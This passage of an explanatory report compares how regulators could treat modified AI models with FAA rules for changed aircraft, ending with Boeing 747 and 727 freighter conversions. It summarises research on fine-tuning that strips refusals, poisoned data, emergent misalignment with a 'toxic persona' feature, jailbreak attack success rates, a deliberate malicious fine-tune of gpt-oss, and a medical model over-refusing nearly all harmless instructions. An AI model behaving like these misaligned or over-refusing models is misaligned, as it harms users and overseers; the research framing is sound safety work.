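A regulator could instead compare how the original and modified versions behave on the same tests. This is the most direct way to decide whether the modified version is a new product, but the modifier would have to run tests just to find out whether testing was required. A short standard comparison for every change, with fuller testing only where the results differ, would reduce that problem. The outcome would still depend on which behaviours the tests covered, as with the missing question about a child's weight.

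The EU already uses intended purpose in its rules for AI systems, the finished products that firms build around models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that modifying a high-risk system can shift responsibility to the modifier, separately from any change to a general-purpose model. One way is to make a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Despite the name, this is closer to aviation's significant change than to its substantial change, because the test is whether the original assessment still fits.

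Intended purpose means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, as summarised by Mayer Brown, would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable without excluding them. The hospital supplier could apply such a test before training anything, and the prescribing tool would plainly raise the question. But the test misses changes that don't affect the purpose, such as quantization that causes more arithmetic errors in doses. The high-risk rules also do not apply until December 2027.

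Under a test based on safeguards, a modified model counts as a new product if the modifier has removed or weakened refusals, filters or monitoring. The test works well for deliberate misuse but is less reliable for accidents, because a firm that weakens a safeguard without noticing will not report it. Some removals are also legitimate. A poisons information service may need answers about lethal doses that a public chatbot should refuse to give, so a lost safeguard is a better reason to examine a model than to ban it.

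US state laws also start from compute but count it differently. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by training in stages. But the law applies only to developers that used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so it does not cover a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model. Covered developers must publish a new report when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the law does not define that phrase.

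New York's legislature paid more attention to distilled models. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would count a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### Four hard cases

| Change | EU compute threshold | Comparison of behaviour | Intended purpose | Safeguards |
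|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny fine-tune that removes refusals | Misses it | Catches it if the tests include harmful requests | Misses it | Catches it |
| A merge of two models | Misses it | Catches it if behaviour shifts | Misses it unless the use changes | Catches it only if safeguards weaken |
| A distilled copy | Depends on the copy's own training | May miss it if the copy is a good imitation | Misses it unless the use changes | Catches it if the copy refuses less |
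| A wrapper that adds payment tools | Misses it | Catches it only if someone tests the whole product | Catches it if the developer's stated purpose excludes payments | Misses it unless the wrapper bypasses a control |

Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens of compliant answers to harmful requests would use about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one five-millionth of the threshold. The model's scores on ordinary tests might barely change. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the fine-tuning had changed that risk significantly, regardless of the compute used. For a less capable model, it would have to identify a change in generality or capabilities, and there may be none. The answer is simpler under the aviation tests, because the developer's evidence was based on a model that refuses such requests, and the fine-tuned model no longer does.

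Averaging the weights of two such models takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, none of which is training. The merged model also has two originals, so it is unclear which one to compare it with. Simple averaging tends to work only between models that descend from the same base model, and that common ancestor can serve as the reference. The committee's scheme has no exact equivalent, because it allows a family of aircraft to have several reference designs but traces each new version back to one of them. Since nobody has tested the merged weights, a merge should probably count as at least a significant change, even when both originals have good test results.

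A distilled copy may not be a modification in the EU's sense, because the smaller model can have entirely new weights. Training a copy with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about half of the Commission's indicative minimum of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. The copy would count as a general-purpose model in its own right only if the Commission found it exceptionally general for its size. In aviation terms, distillation is the clearest case of a substantial change. Hardly any of the original model's test results can serve as evidence about the copy, which may have learned to give the original's answers without learning when to refuse.

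The payment wrapper changes no weights, so the EU's rule for modified models does not apply. The rules for high-risk systems might not apply either, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying their bills. But a misreading that used to produce a wrong sentence can now send money to the wrong account. The FAA committee's addendum recognises that a product's functions can change without any physical change, for example through new software, and it includes intended use among the assumptions behind a certificate. If the original developer tested a model that only wrote text, those tests did not cover one that spends money. The grade of the change therefore has to apply to the complete product with its tools connected, because the two model files are identical.

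## What a modifier must test again

The antenna firm does not have to retest the airliner's landing gear, because the antenna does not affect it, and the hospital supplier would like to skip most of the base model's tests for the same reason. How much either firm may skip depends on how far the effects of its change extend. Aircraft engineers can often determine where those effects stop. Experiments since 2023 suggest that a firm fine-tuning a language model cannot determine this just from what it trained the model to do.

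### How engineers draw the affected area

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), which also proposed the definitions of significant and substantial changes, recommends treating an area as affected if it needs a new demonstration of compliance. An area may need one because the change has invalidated the original demonstration or made newer rules apply to it. Areas include physical parts and characteristics such as handling and pilot workload.

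The applicant breaks the whole aircraft down into components, functions and characteristics, and assigns each to one of four categories. The committee gives the example of an airliner with a new wing:

| Category | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The applicant changes it on purpose | The wing |
| Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions it works under change | The fuselage structure that the wing is fastened to |
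| Undetermined | Nobody yet knows whether its conditions change | The fuselage well forward and aft of the wing |
| Unaffected | Its conditions stay the same | Any part of the fuselage where the loads match the original's |

Most of the investigation concerns the undetermined parts. Engineers might attach strain gauges along the fuselage, fly a set of manoeuvres and compare the readings with those from the original aircraft. If the readings differ, they add that stretch of fuselage to the affected area and measure further out until the readings match, which marks the area's boundary.

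The final certification plan must settle whether each part is affected by the modification. A part counts as affected if the applicant does not investigate it, if the investigation is inconclusive, or if proving that nothing has changed would take as much work as showing compliance again.

Some rules extend the area further. Section 25.1309, for example, covers the safety of all the aircraft's systems together. A new cockpit display is physically connected only to its bracket and wiring, but its failure may mislead the crew or disturb other systems. The applicant has to trace such a failure through every system that contributes to it. Similarly, adding a wireless access point extends the area to every flight-critical component on the same data network. But a firm that upgrades the flight deck's instruments does not have to reassess the landing gear's controls, because they do not contribute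 to the instruments' failures.

Applicants must define the affected area before requesting an exception where the newest rules would be impractical, and the committee does not let them shrink the area to save money. An affected area remains affected even if old data cover it. The applicant may cite the original tests if they had enough margin to cover the new conditions, but it must still show that they are sufficient.

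### The argument for reusing evidence

The reasoning behind this method is roughly as follows:

1. The regulator found that the original product complied.
2. The change reaches only area A.
3. Nothing outside A has changed, including the conditions under which it works.
4. So the original findings outside A still hold, and only A needs new evidence.

The argument is valid, so its strength depends on its premises. The first is doubtful for AI because no regulator has certified the base model, and the supplier can at best rely on the developer's own tests instead. For aircraft, physics supports the second premise. Loads travel through structure and current through wires, so an engineer can predict where to look and then measure.

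Fine-tuning gives much less reason to expect a boundary. In the usual method, training searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the desired answers more likely:

minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(answer | instructions, prompt; θ + Δθ)

The training loss is summed over the training examples only, so it does not penalise changes in the model's answers to other prompts. The same weights also contribute to many behaviours. A change that helps the model interpret a ward abbreviation may therefore affect how it answers a question about poisons, and only tests can show whether it does.

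### Harmless training and weakened refusals

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface and the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They trained each model for one pass through public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received the worst score.

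| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The damage was uneven. For instance, refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakened more than some others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse, so two firms could train the same model on the same data for the same purpose and end up with different affected areas. Qi and colleagues also found that deliberately poisoned training data can cause harmful behaviour that standard safety tests miss.

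Those models are old, but researchers have since found similar effects in newer ones, including models fine-tuned for medicine. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune* that fine-tuning on even harmless medical or legal data can make a model comply with requests that its base model refused. Their software measures refusals and ability separately, and includes an ability test for the field in which the model was fine-tuned. A supplier that checked only medical accuracy could miss that its model had stopped refusing some requests. The team works for Lexsi Labs, which makes the repair software presented in the paper, so the team has an interest in the problem being serious.

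Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries about subjects such as covert poisoning, overdoses and drug interactions. Many sounded like legitimate clinical questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries. Among medical fine-tunes from the same Llama family, UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, while another did so for only 4.8%. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a model is just from knowing that a firm has fine-tuned it for medicine.

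Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, got a different result for UltraMedical. They gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, for example to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven medical models, including the UltraMedical models, broke medical ethics rules less often than their counterparts. The other seven did not, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.451).

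These two results are compatible because writing an answer about a lethal dose and carrying out a harmful order are different behaviours. But they make it hard to say that a fine-tune has "preserved safety" in general. Each behaviour needs its own comparison, just as engineers check each stretch of fuselage separately.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviours other than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares the general model Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version of the same size and architecture. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information, following the order of events and treating demographic groups fairly. This is only one pair of models, but those measures are closer than refusals to what a ward doctor would worry about.

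### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Under the argument for reusing evidence, the fine-tuning should have affected only the model's answers about programming.

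In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas.

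Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the corresponding correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the problem. When the team mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. This is mostly reassuring for the hospital supplier, since its notes are largely accurate. It would have more reason to worry if it had mistakenly trained on draft prescriptions from before doctors corrected them.

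Training on bad advice about cars can make a model recommend crime. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the base model has already learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Training on bad advice then strengthens its internal representation of a malicious character, which influences its answers on every subject. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had previously behaved well.

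Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training could induce misalignment, but that the result was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. Wang and colleagues found that training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

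Most modifiers should therefore probably not expect emergent misalignment. But it is a clear counterexample to the second premise, because a firm could describe exactly what it changed and an expert reading that description would still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

### Safety that survives, and cheap repairs

Some fine-tuned models change very little. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Including repeated runs and different settings, they tested 357 models with 440 harmful prompts. Gemma-3-4B-IT barely changed when trained and tested in English. Qwen3-0.6B complied less often in most languages, although the team suspects that it may simply have got worse at everything.

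But the same Gemma model, trained on the Portuguese translation of the data, complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A supplier that tested only in English could have missed this. Changes in safety were also largely independent of changes in general ability, so a stable score on a general knowledge test is not evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests as often as before.

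A small amount of fine-tuning can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment caused by earlier training on insecure code. That result may not generalise. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

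Adding safety examples to the training data helps too. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 to 1,000 safety examples added, the rate was around 20%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that protects the internal patterns linked to refusal, and reports that refusals stayed strong after training on medical questions, while ordinary fine-tuning weakened them.

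Other methods repair the finished model without further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the base model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that an internal output h becomes:

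h′ = h + βr

Here r is the refusal direction, and β increases as h more closely resembles the model's activity on harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, β should be near zero, leaving h almost unchanged. The team tested this on public models fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance, and reports much better refusals with little loss of ability in those fields.

A simple test can misleadingly suggest that a model's safety survived modification. Before any repair, one of their medical models refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard set, but an automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusals still succeeded 31% of the time. A simpler version of the repair cut this to 4%, although the success rate of one of the other attacks rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

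A repair is also another modification with its own affected area. Seth and colleagues' software can patch a model in seconds, but their procedure repeats the safety and ability tests before deployment. They also advise against certifying a model on a higher refusal rate alone, since a model can raise it by refusing legitimate requests. Most of these repair methods need the weights, so a supplier with only interface access would depend on the original developer to apply them.

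### Comparing a model's internals before and after

Model diffing, in which researchers compare the internal activity or outputs of the original and modified models, is the closest thing AI has to the strain gauges. If it could reliably show where nothing has changed, the supplier could reclassify whole groups of behaviours from "undetermined" to "unaffected".

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased. They then strengthened or weakened each of the top 1,000 to see whether the model's behaviour changed, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models from the others, and sometimes signalled a problem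 before the team's ordinary tests detected one.

Simpler comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning can also reveal what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training leaves signs of its subject in the model's activity. Researchers find these signs by averaging the difference in activity between the two versions over the first few words of generic text, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the probabilities the two versions give each possible next word, and finds traces of the fine-tuning even in text on unrelated subjects.

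Given these findings, a modifier may be able to detect an unexpected change without guessing which question would reveal it. But if training on one subject leaves traces in text about anything, the readings will not fall to zero even on unrelated subjects. Someone would then have to decide how large a difference matters, and there is no agreed figure.

The instruments are also less dependable than strain gauges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning introduced a given feature. Some apparent differences come from the method itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which researchers knew which features two models shared. A difference between shared and exclusive features appeared when the comparison tool had 1,024 units to represent 700 features and vanished when it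 had 4,096 units for 450, so it came at least partly from how the researchers set up the tool. Researchers also measure success differently. One method's developers count the suspicious inputs it flags, while the developers of another method grade a written description of the fine-tuning, so a regulator could not tell from the published figures which works better.

For now, model diffing is more useful for finding extra things to test than for justifying fewer tests. It can show that something has changed, but finding no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

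### Testing the worst modification in advance

Before release, the original developer can also make and test the most dangerous modification it thinks an outsider could realistically achieve. If that version is acceptable, milder modifications should be too. In the committee's terms, the test results are then old data with enough margin to cover new conditions.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a proper assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

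They worked on a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two fields:

- **Biology.** The model learned to search the web while working on biology questions, including a set in which it had to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.
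- **Cybersecurity.** The model practised on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions, with a computer terminal and web access.

The researchers tested the model's biology skills with four sets of questions on topics such as fixing failed experiments, and the non-profit SecureBio ran four more. They tested its cybersecurity skills with professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks that it had to break into. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields.

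In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and they say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

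This is useful evidence that most modifiers could not afford to produce. A small firm that fine-tunes gpt-oss for accounting does not need to repeat a multimillion-dollar biology experiment. But the limit holds only for the methods the developer tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that further training on the hazardous biology texts they had filtered out might have made the model more capable. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison understates what those models could do. A limit measured in August 2025 is also weak evidence of what somebody could achieve with training methods and tools that appeared later.

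For a hospital, the larger gap is that the experiment measured how dangerous someone could deliberately make the model, not how much its safety behaviours could weaken by accident. A model may be far from able to help with a biological weapon and still stop asking for a child's weight. To find out how large these accidental losses could be, the developer would have to fine-tune its model on many ordinary datasets and record how far each safety behaviour declined. Hawkins and colleagues' experiments are a start, though they covered only small models and mainly one kind of behaviour.

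### "Similarly safe" models in the EU's Code of Practice

EU rules already allow one model's assessment to support another's, within limits. Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Those providers must assess "systemic risks" (large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons).

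A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model that has already gone through the Code's process, if it meets several conditions for each systemic risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference in the models' design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The provider must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which is easy if it developed that model and much harder if someone else did.

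If a model qualifies, its provider does not have to arrange the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provider may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

This rule follows the argument for reusing evidence, and it sensibly checks the second premise by requiring the provider to run benchmarks rather than just assert that nothing relevant has changed. The check suits systemic risks, because a model that knows less about pathogens is less useful to a terrorist. It could mislead for a prescribing assistant, which becomes more dangerous if it scores lower on a medical test. The hospital supplier could not use the rule anyway, because its fine-tune is far below the EU's compute threshold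 and the 70-billion-parameter model it started from would not normally count as posing systemic risk.

### What the hospital supplier should test

The fine-tune and the prescribing wrapper affect the product in different ways, so the supplier should assess them separately before testing them together.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and given the evidence above, the supplier has no good grounds for claiming in advance that any behaviour is unaffected. Under the committee's default rule, whatever the supplier does not investigate counts as affected. Retesting is less of a burden for the supplier than for the antenna firm, because the supplier can rerun thousands of automated questions overnight, while the antenna firm would have to book an aircraft and a pilot for each flight test.

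The wrapper does not change the weights. Given the same input and settings, the model behaves as it did before, so the developer's results remain true of the model itself. But the inputs now include standing instructions and entries from a drug list, and the output may become a draft prescription. Like the fuselage next to the new wing, the model is unaltered but works under different conditions. Nakao and Takemoto, for example, took 17 models that often followed harmful orders and added a short reminder to their prompts to behave responsibly. On average, this cut the rate of violations only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One medical model, medgemma-4b-it, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, which made it useless as a hospital assistant.

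The table applies this to the supplier's product. It assumes that the developer published its test results and that the supplier has the weights.

| Evidence | After the fine-tune | After adding the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed to load the model | Holds, if the size and number format are the same | Holds for the model; new test for the whole product |
| Worst-case test of dangerous capabilities | Holds, if the developer tried stronger training than the supplier's | Holds only if the developer also gave the model comparable tools |
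| General knowledge and reasoning scores | Repeat | Holds for the model alone; repeat a sample with the standing instructions |
| Refusal of harmful requests, plain and under attack | Repeat, in every language the wards use | Repeat with the instructions and tool in place |
| Willingness to answer legitimate clinical questions | Repeat | Repeat |
| Fair treatment of different patient groups | Repeat | Repeat on draft prescriptions |
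| Prompting for missing facts, such as a child's weight | Repeat if the developer tested it; otherwise a new test on both versions | New test: does the product draft a prescription anyway? |
| Understanding of ward abbreviations | New test | Repeat with the drug list connected |
| Disclosure of patient details from the training notes | New test | New test for details from the hospital's records |
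| Choice of the right patient, drug and dose | New test of the model's dosing advice | New test of the complete product |

Only the first two rows contain results that still hold after the fine-tune, and only under certain conditions. The wrapper leaves somewhat more of the results valid, but most of these concern the model on its own rather than the product the hospital is buying.

Where the table calls for a repeat, the supplier should test the base model and the fine-tuned one with the same questions, settings and judge. Otherwise it may mistake a difference in method for a difference between models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about a fine-tune's effects could change with the choice of benchmark or evaluator. Fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions,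 and automated judges scored them unreliably. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers, particularly where the two models differ.

One round of tests may also not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation to get a robust estimate. The supplier mainly needs to test the file thoroughly if it sells one fixed file, but if it plans to retrain every month on new notes, it also needs to know how much the results vary between training runs.

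The number of cases matters as well. Suppose the supplier writes 300 requests for children's prescriptions that leave out the weight, and the product prompts for it every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the supplier could say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the cases resemble real requests. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. A busy hospital might consider even that rate too high, and could add a check outside the model that blocks any child's prescription without a recorded weight. The supplier could test that check exhaustively, because it is a few lines of ordinary software.

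## Certifying a change without the original design data

The hospital supplier planned its tests on the assumption that the original developer had published its results. A firm that modifies aircraft often has less information. It usually lacks the loads that the manufacturer designed the structure to carry, the stress reports that show how much spare strength the structure has, and the safety assessments of what happens when a system fails. It also lacks the reasons for the manufacturer's choices, such as why a beam is no thicker or why two cables are routed separately.

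The firm can fill some of these gaps. Operators have the manufacturer's structural repair manual, which gives many dimensions and materials. The firm can also measure a real aircraft, test parts of it, and assume the worst wherever it doesn't know. The older US rules for airliners, Civil Air Regulations part 4b, allowed this last method. An applicant could either closely approximate the real distribution of loads or represent it conservatively. An engineer who cannot tell how two supports share a weight may therefore design each one for the largest share it could plausibly take, which makes the structure safe but heavier than necessary.

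In the 1980s and 1990s, several US companies used STCs to turn old passenger jets into freighters. They removed the seats, installed equipment for holding containers and cut a large cargo door in the side. Many of the converted aircraft were unsafe, and the disputes that followed tested each of these substitutes for the manufacturer's data.

### The Boeing 747 conversions

In 1988 the FAA approved two STCs for converting the Boeing 747-100. The cargo door needed a hole of 324 square feet, and the design left the fuselage skin in front of it without reinforcement. The FAA (1996) later explained that its Atlanta office had mistakenly found the design identical to a conversion it had approved before. GATX-Airlog bought the certificates and converted nine more aircraft. In 1994 it applied for an STC for the 747-200 and received it based on the same data. Two further STCs then raised the permitted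 cargo weight on the assumption that the earlier data were sound, which left five approvals dependent on the same faulty evidence.

The rules required the fuselage to survive a dive at 2.5g (two and a half times the force of gravity) with a safety factor of 1.5, or 3.75g. The FAA calculated that a fully loaded converted aircraft with its weight far forward could withstand only 55% of that, or about 2.1g. It also estimated that a 747 typically encounters turbulence or a manoeuvre above 2.0g once every 15,000 flight hours. In 1991 one of the converted aircraft had recovered from a 3.0g dive with a partial load. The FAA estimated that the forces were only 10% below the level that would have collapsed the fuselage, and that another 6,700 pounds of cargo near the front could have caused a collapse.

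The FAA considered ordering the operators to reinforce the structure, but nobody had generated the internal loads data, which show how forces divide among the skin, frames and beams. Without them, nobody could calculate how much metal to add. The agency therefore cut the maximum payload from 220,000 pounds to 120,000, in a directive that took effect in January 1996. The average load had been about 150,000 pounds, and the operators withdrew all ten aircraft from service.

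GATX-Airlog's president, Rick Hatton, acknowledged that the designers of the cargo door had not substantiated the loads. But he told Warwick, a reporter for the trade magazine Flight International, that the ten aircraft had flown 83,000 hours without structural problems. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the FAA's rate the whole fleet would have met a force above 2.0g only five or six times, and each would have been dangerous only if the aircraft was carrying heavy cargo in the wrong places.

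To design a repair, the company needed a finite-element model, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each. Hatton said that only Boeing and Israel Aircraft Industries had FAA-approved models of the 747, and both competed with him for conversions. A quick analysis at the Israeli company used stand-in structure, and the FAA did not approve the resulting repair kit, but a fuller analysis succeeded. More than two years after the grounding, Norris reported that the FAA had approved 12 sets of modification instructions and that four more were nearly complete. Warwick reported that the engineering cost more than $5 million and nearly exhausted the company's resources. The operators' losses led to lawsuits.

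### The strength of the Boeing 727 floors

Some of the same companies had converted Boeing 727s by similar methods, so the FAA sent a team of engineers to look at those too. The team identified more than ten STCs, held by four companies and covering over 300 aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1997) reports that every aircraft the team inspected still had its original passenger floor beams, with no reinforcement. The team found no data in the documents behind the STCs showing that these beams could carry the approved cargo.

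The STCs typically allowed containers of 8,000 pounds, each 88 inches long:

8,000 ÷ 88 ≈ 90 pounds per inch of floor

In passenger use, the limit on the same beams had been 34.5 pounds per inch, so the permitted load had risen by a factor of about 2.6.

This was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the floor was too weak. The engineers worried most about a strong downward gust. The aircraft drops, the containers tend to stay where they are, and the locks that hold them pull the floor beams upward. One commenter pointed out that in such a gust a passenger floor also has to hold down the cargo beneath it, for a total of 81 pounds per inch. The FAA agreed with that figure in its final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1999). But passenger seating spreads the load over every beam, while the locks hold a container only at its edges, so a few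 beams take most of the force.

The team expressed the floor's strength as a margin of safety:

margin of safety = (allowable stress ÷ applied stress) − 1

Allowable stress is the most stress the beam can withstand. Applied stress is the stress that the limit load, the worst load the rules specify, would produce in the beam, multiplied by the safety factor of 1.5. The limit load here was a gust that an aircraft can expect to meet about once in its lifetime. A margin of zero means the beam just meets the rules.

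The team calculated margins between −0.55 and −0.63. To see what they mean for an aircraft in a gust, the safety factor has to come out again:

| | Margin of −0.55 | Margin of −0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowable ÷ applied stress (margin + 1) | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Allowable ÷ stress at limit load (× 1.5) | 0.675 | 0.555 |

If stress rises in proportion to load, the floor would fail at roughly 56% to 68% of the limit load, the worst load it was meant to meet, when it should have survived 150%. The converted 747s had a stronger floor, which could take about 75% of the gust load with the 1.5 safety factor included. That is about 112.5% of the limit load, so the floor would barely have survived the gust itself.

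The lower figure also implies roughly the weight limit that the FAA proposed, which was about 3,000 pounds. If the floor had 37% of the required strength, it could carry about 37% of 8,000 pounds, or 2,960 pounds.

Inspections would not have prevented such a failure, because these beams break at a stress only 10% above the stress that permanently bends them. Bending alone could also be fatal, because control cables and fuel lines run through holes in the beams, and a bent beam could jam the cables or break the lines.

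### Service history and the 300-year estimate

The FAA proposed its limits in July 1997, and the operators and STC holders fought them for a year and a half. Their simplest argument was that the converted 727s had flown safely. The FAA replied that about a third of the aircraft had been flying as freighters for three years or less, and that most made only two flights a day. The largest operator's containers averaged slightly more than half the maximum weight. FedEx's typical loads stressed the floor about as much as passengers had. The aircraft had been safe mainly because their operators rarely carried the full loads that the STCs allowed.

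FedEx also submitted a risk assessment, in which it estimated one dangerous event every 300 years. It started from five pilot reports of extreme gusts in about 50 million flight hours. It doubled the number to be cautious, which gave one per 5 million hours, and then considered how often such a gust would coincide with heavy containers.

The FAA found two serious errors in this. The five reports were only examples that the agency had picked from 87 reports of severe turbulence because those operators had taken the gust's size from the flight recorder. Operators did not have to measure gusts, and they had to report turbulence only if it caused injuries or damage that they detected. The count was therefore a poor measure of how often extreme gusts occur.

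In its estimate, FedEx had also counted only gusts at or above the limit load, as if the aircraft were sound. But a floor that fails at 56% to 68% of that load can collapse in much milder gusts, which are far more common.

### Tests that did not represent the aircraft

FedEx ran three physical tests, and each made the floor look stronger than it was.

In the first test, engineers turned a container upside down in a frame to see how its weight divided among the locks. The side locks carried 35% to 40%, which left less for the floor beams than the 80% the FAA had assumed. But the load sat exactly in the middle of the container, and the frame represented only one position on the aircraft. FedEx had also placed the container facing the opposite way from usual, which put the container's strong back wall close to a side lock. Even so, the back wall carried 43% of the load. Two such containers back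 to back would put 86% of one container's weight on the beams between them, so the FAA's 80% was not extreme.

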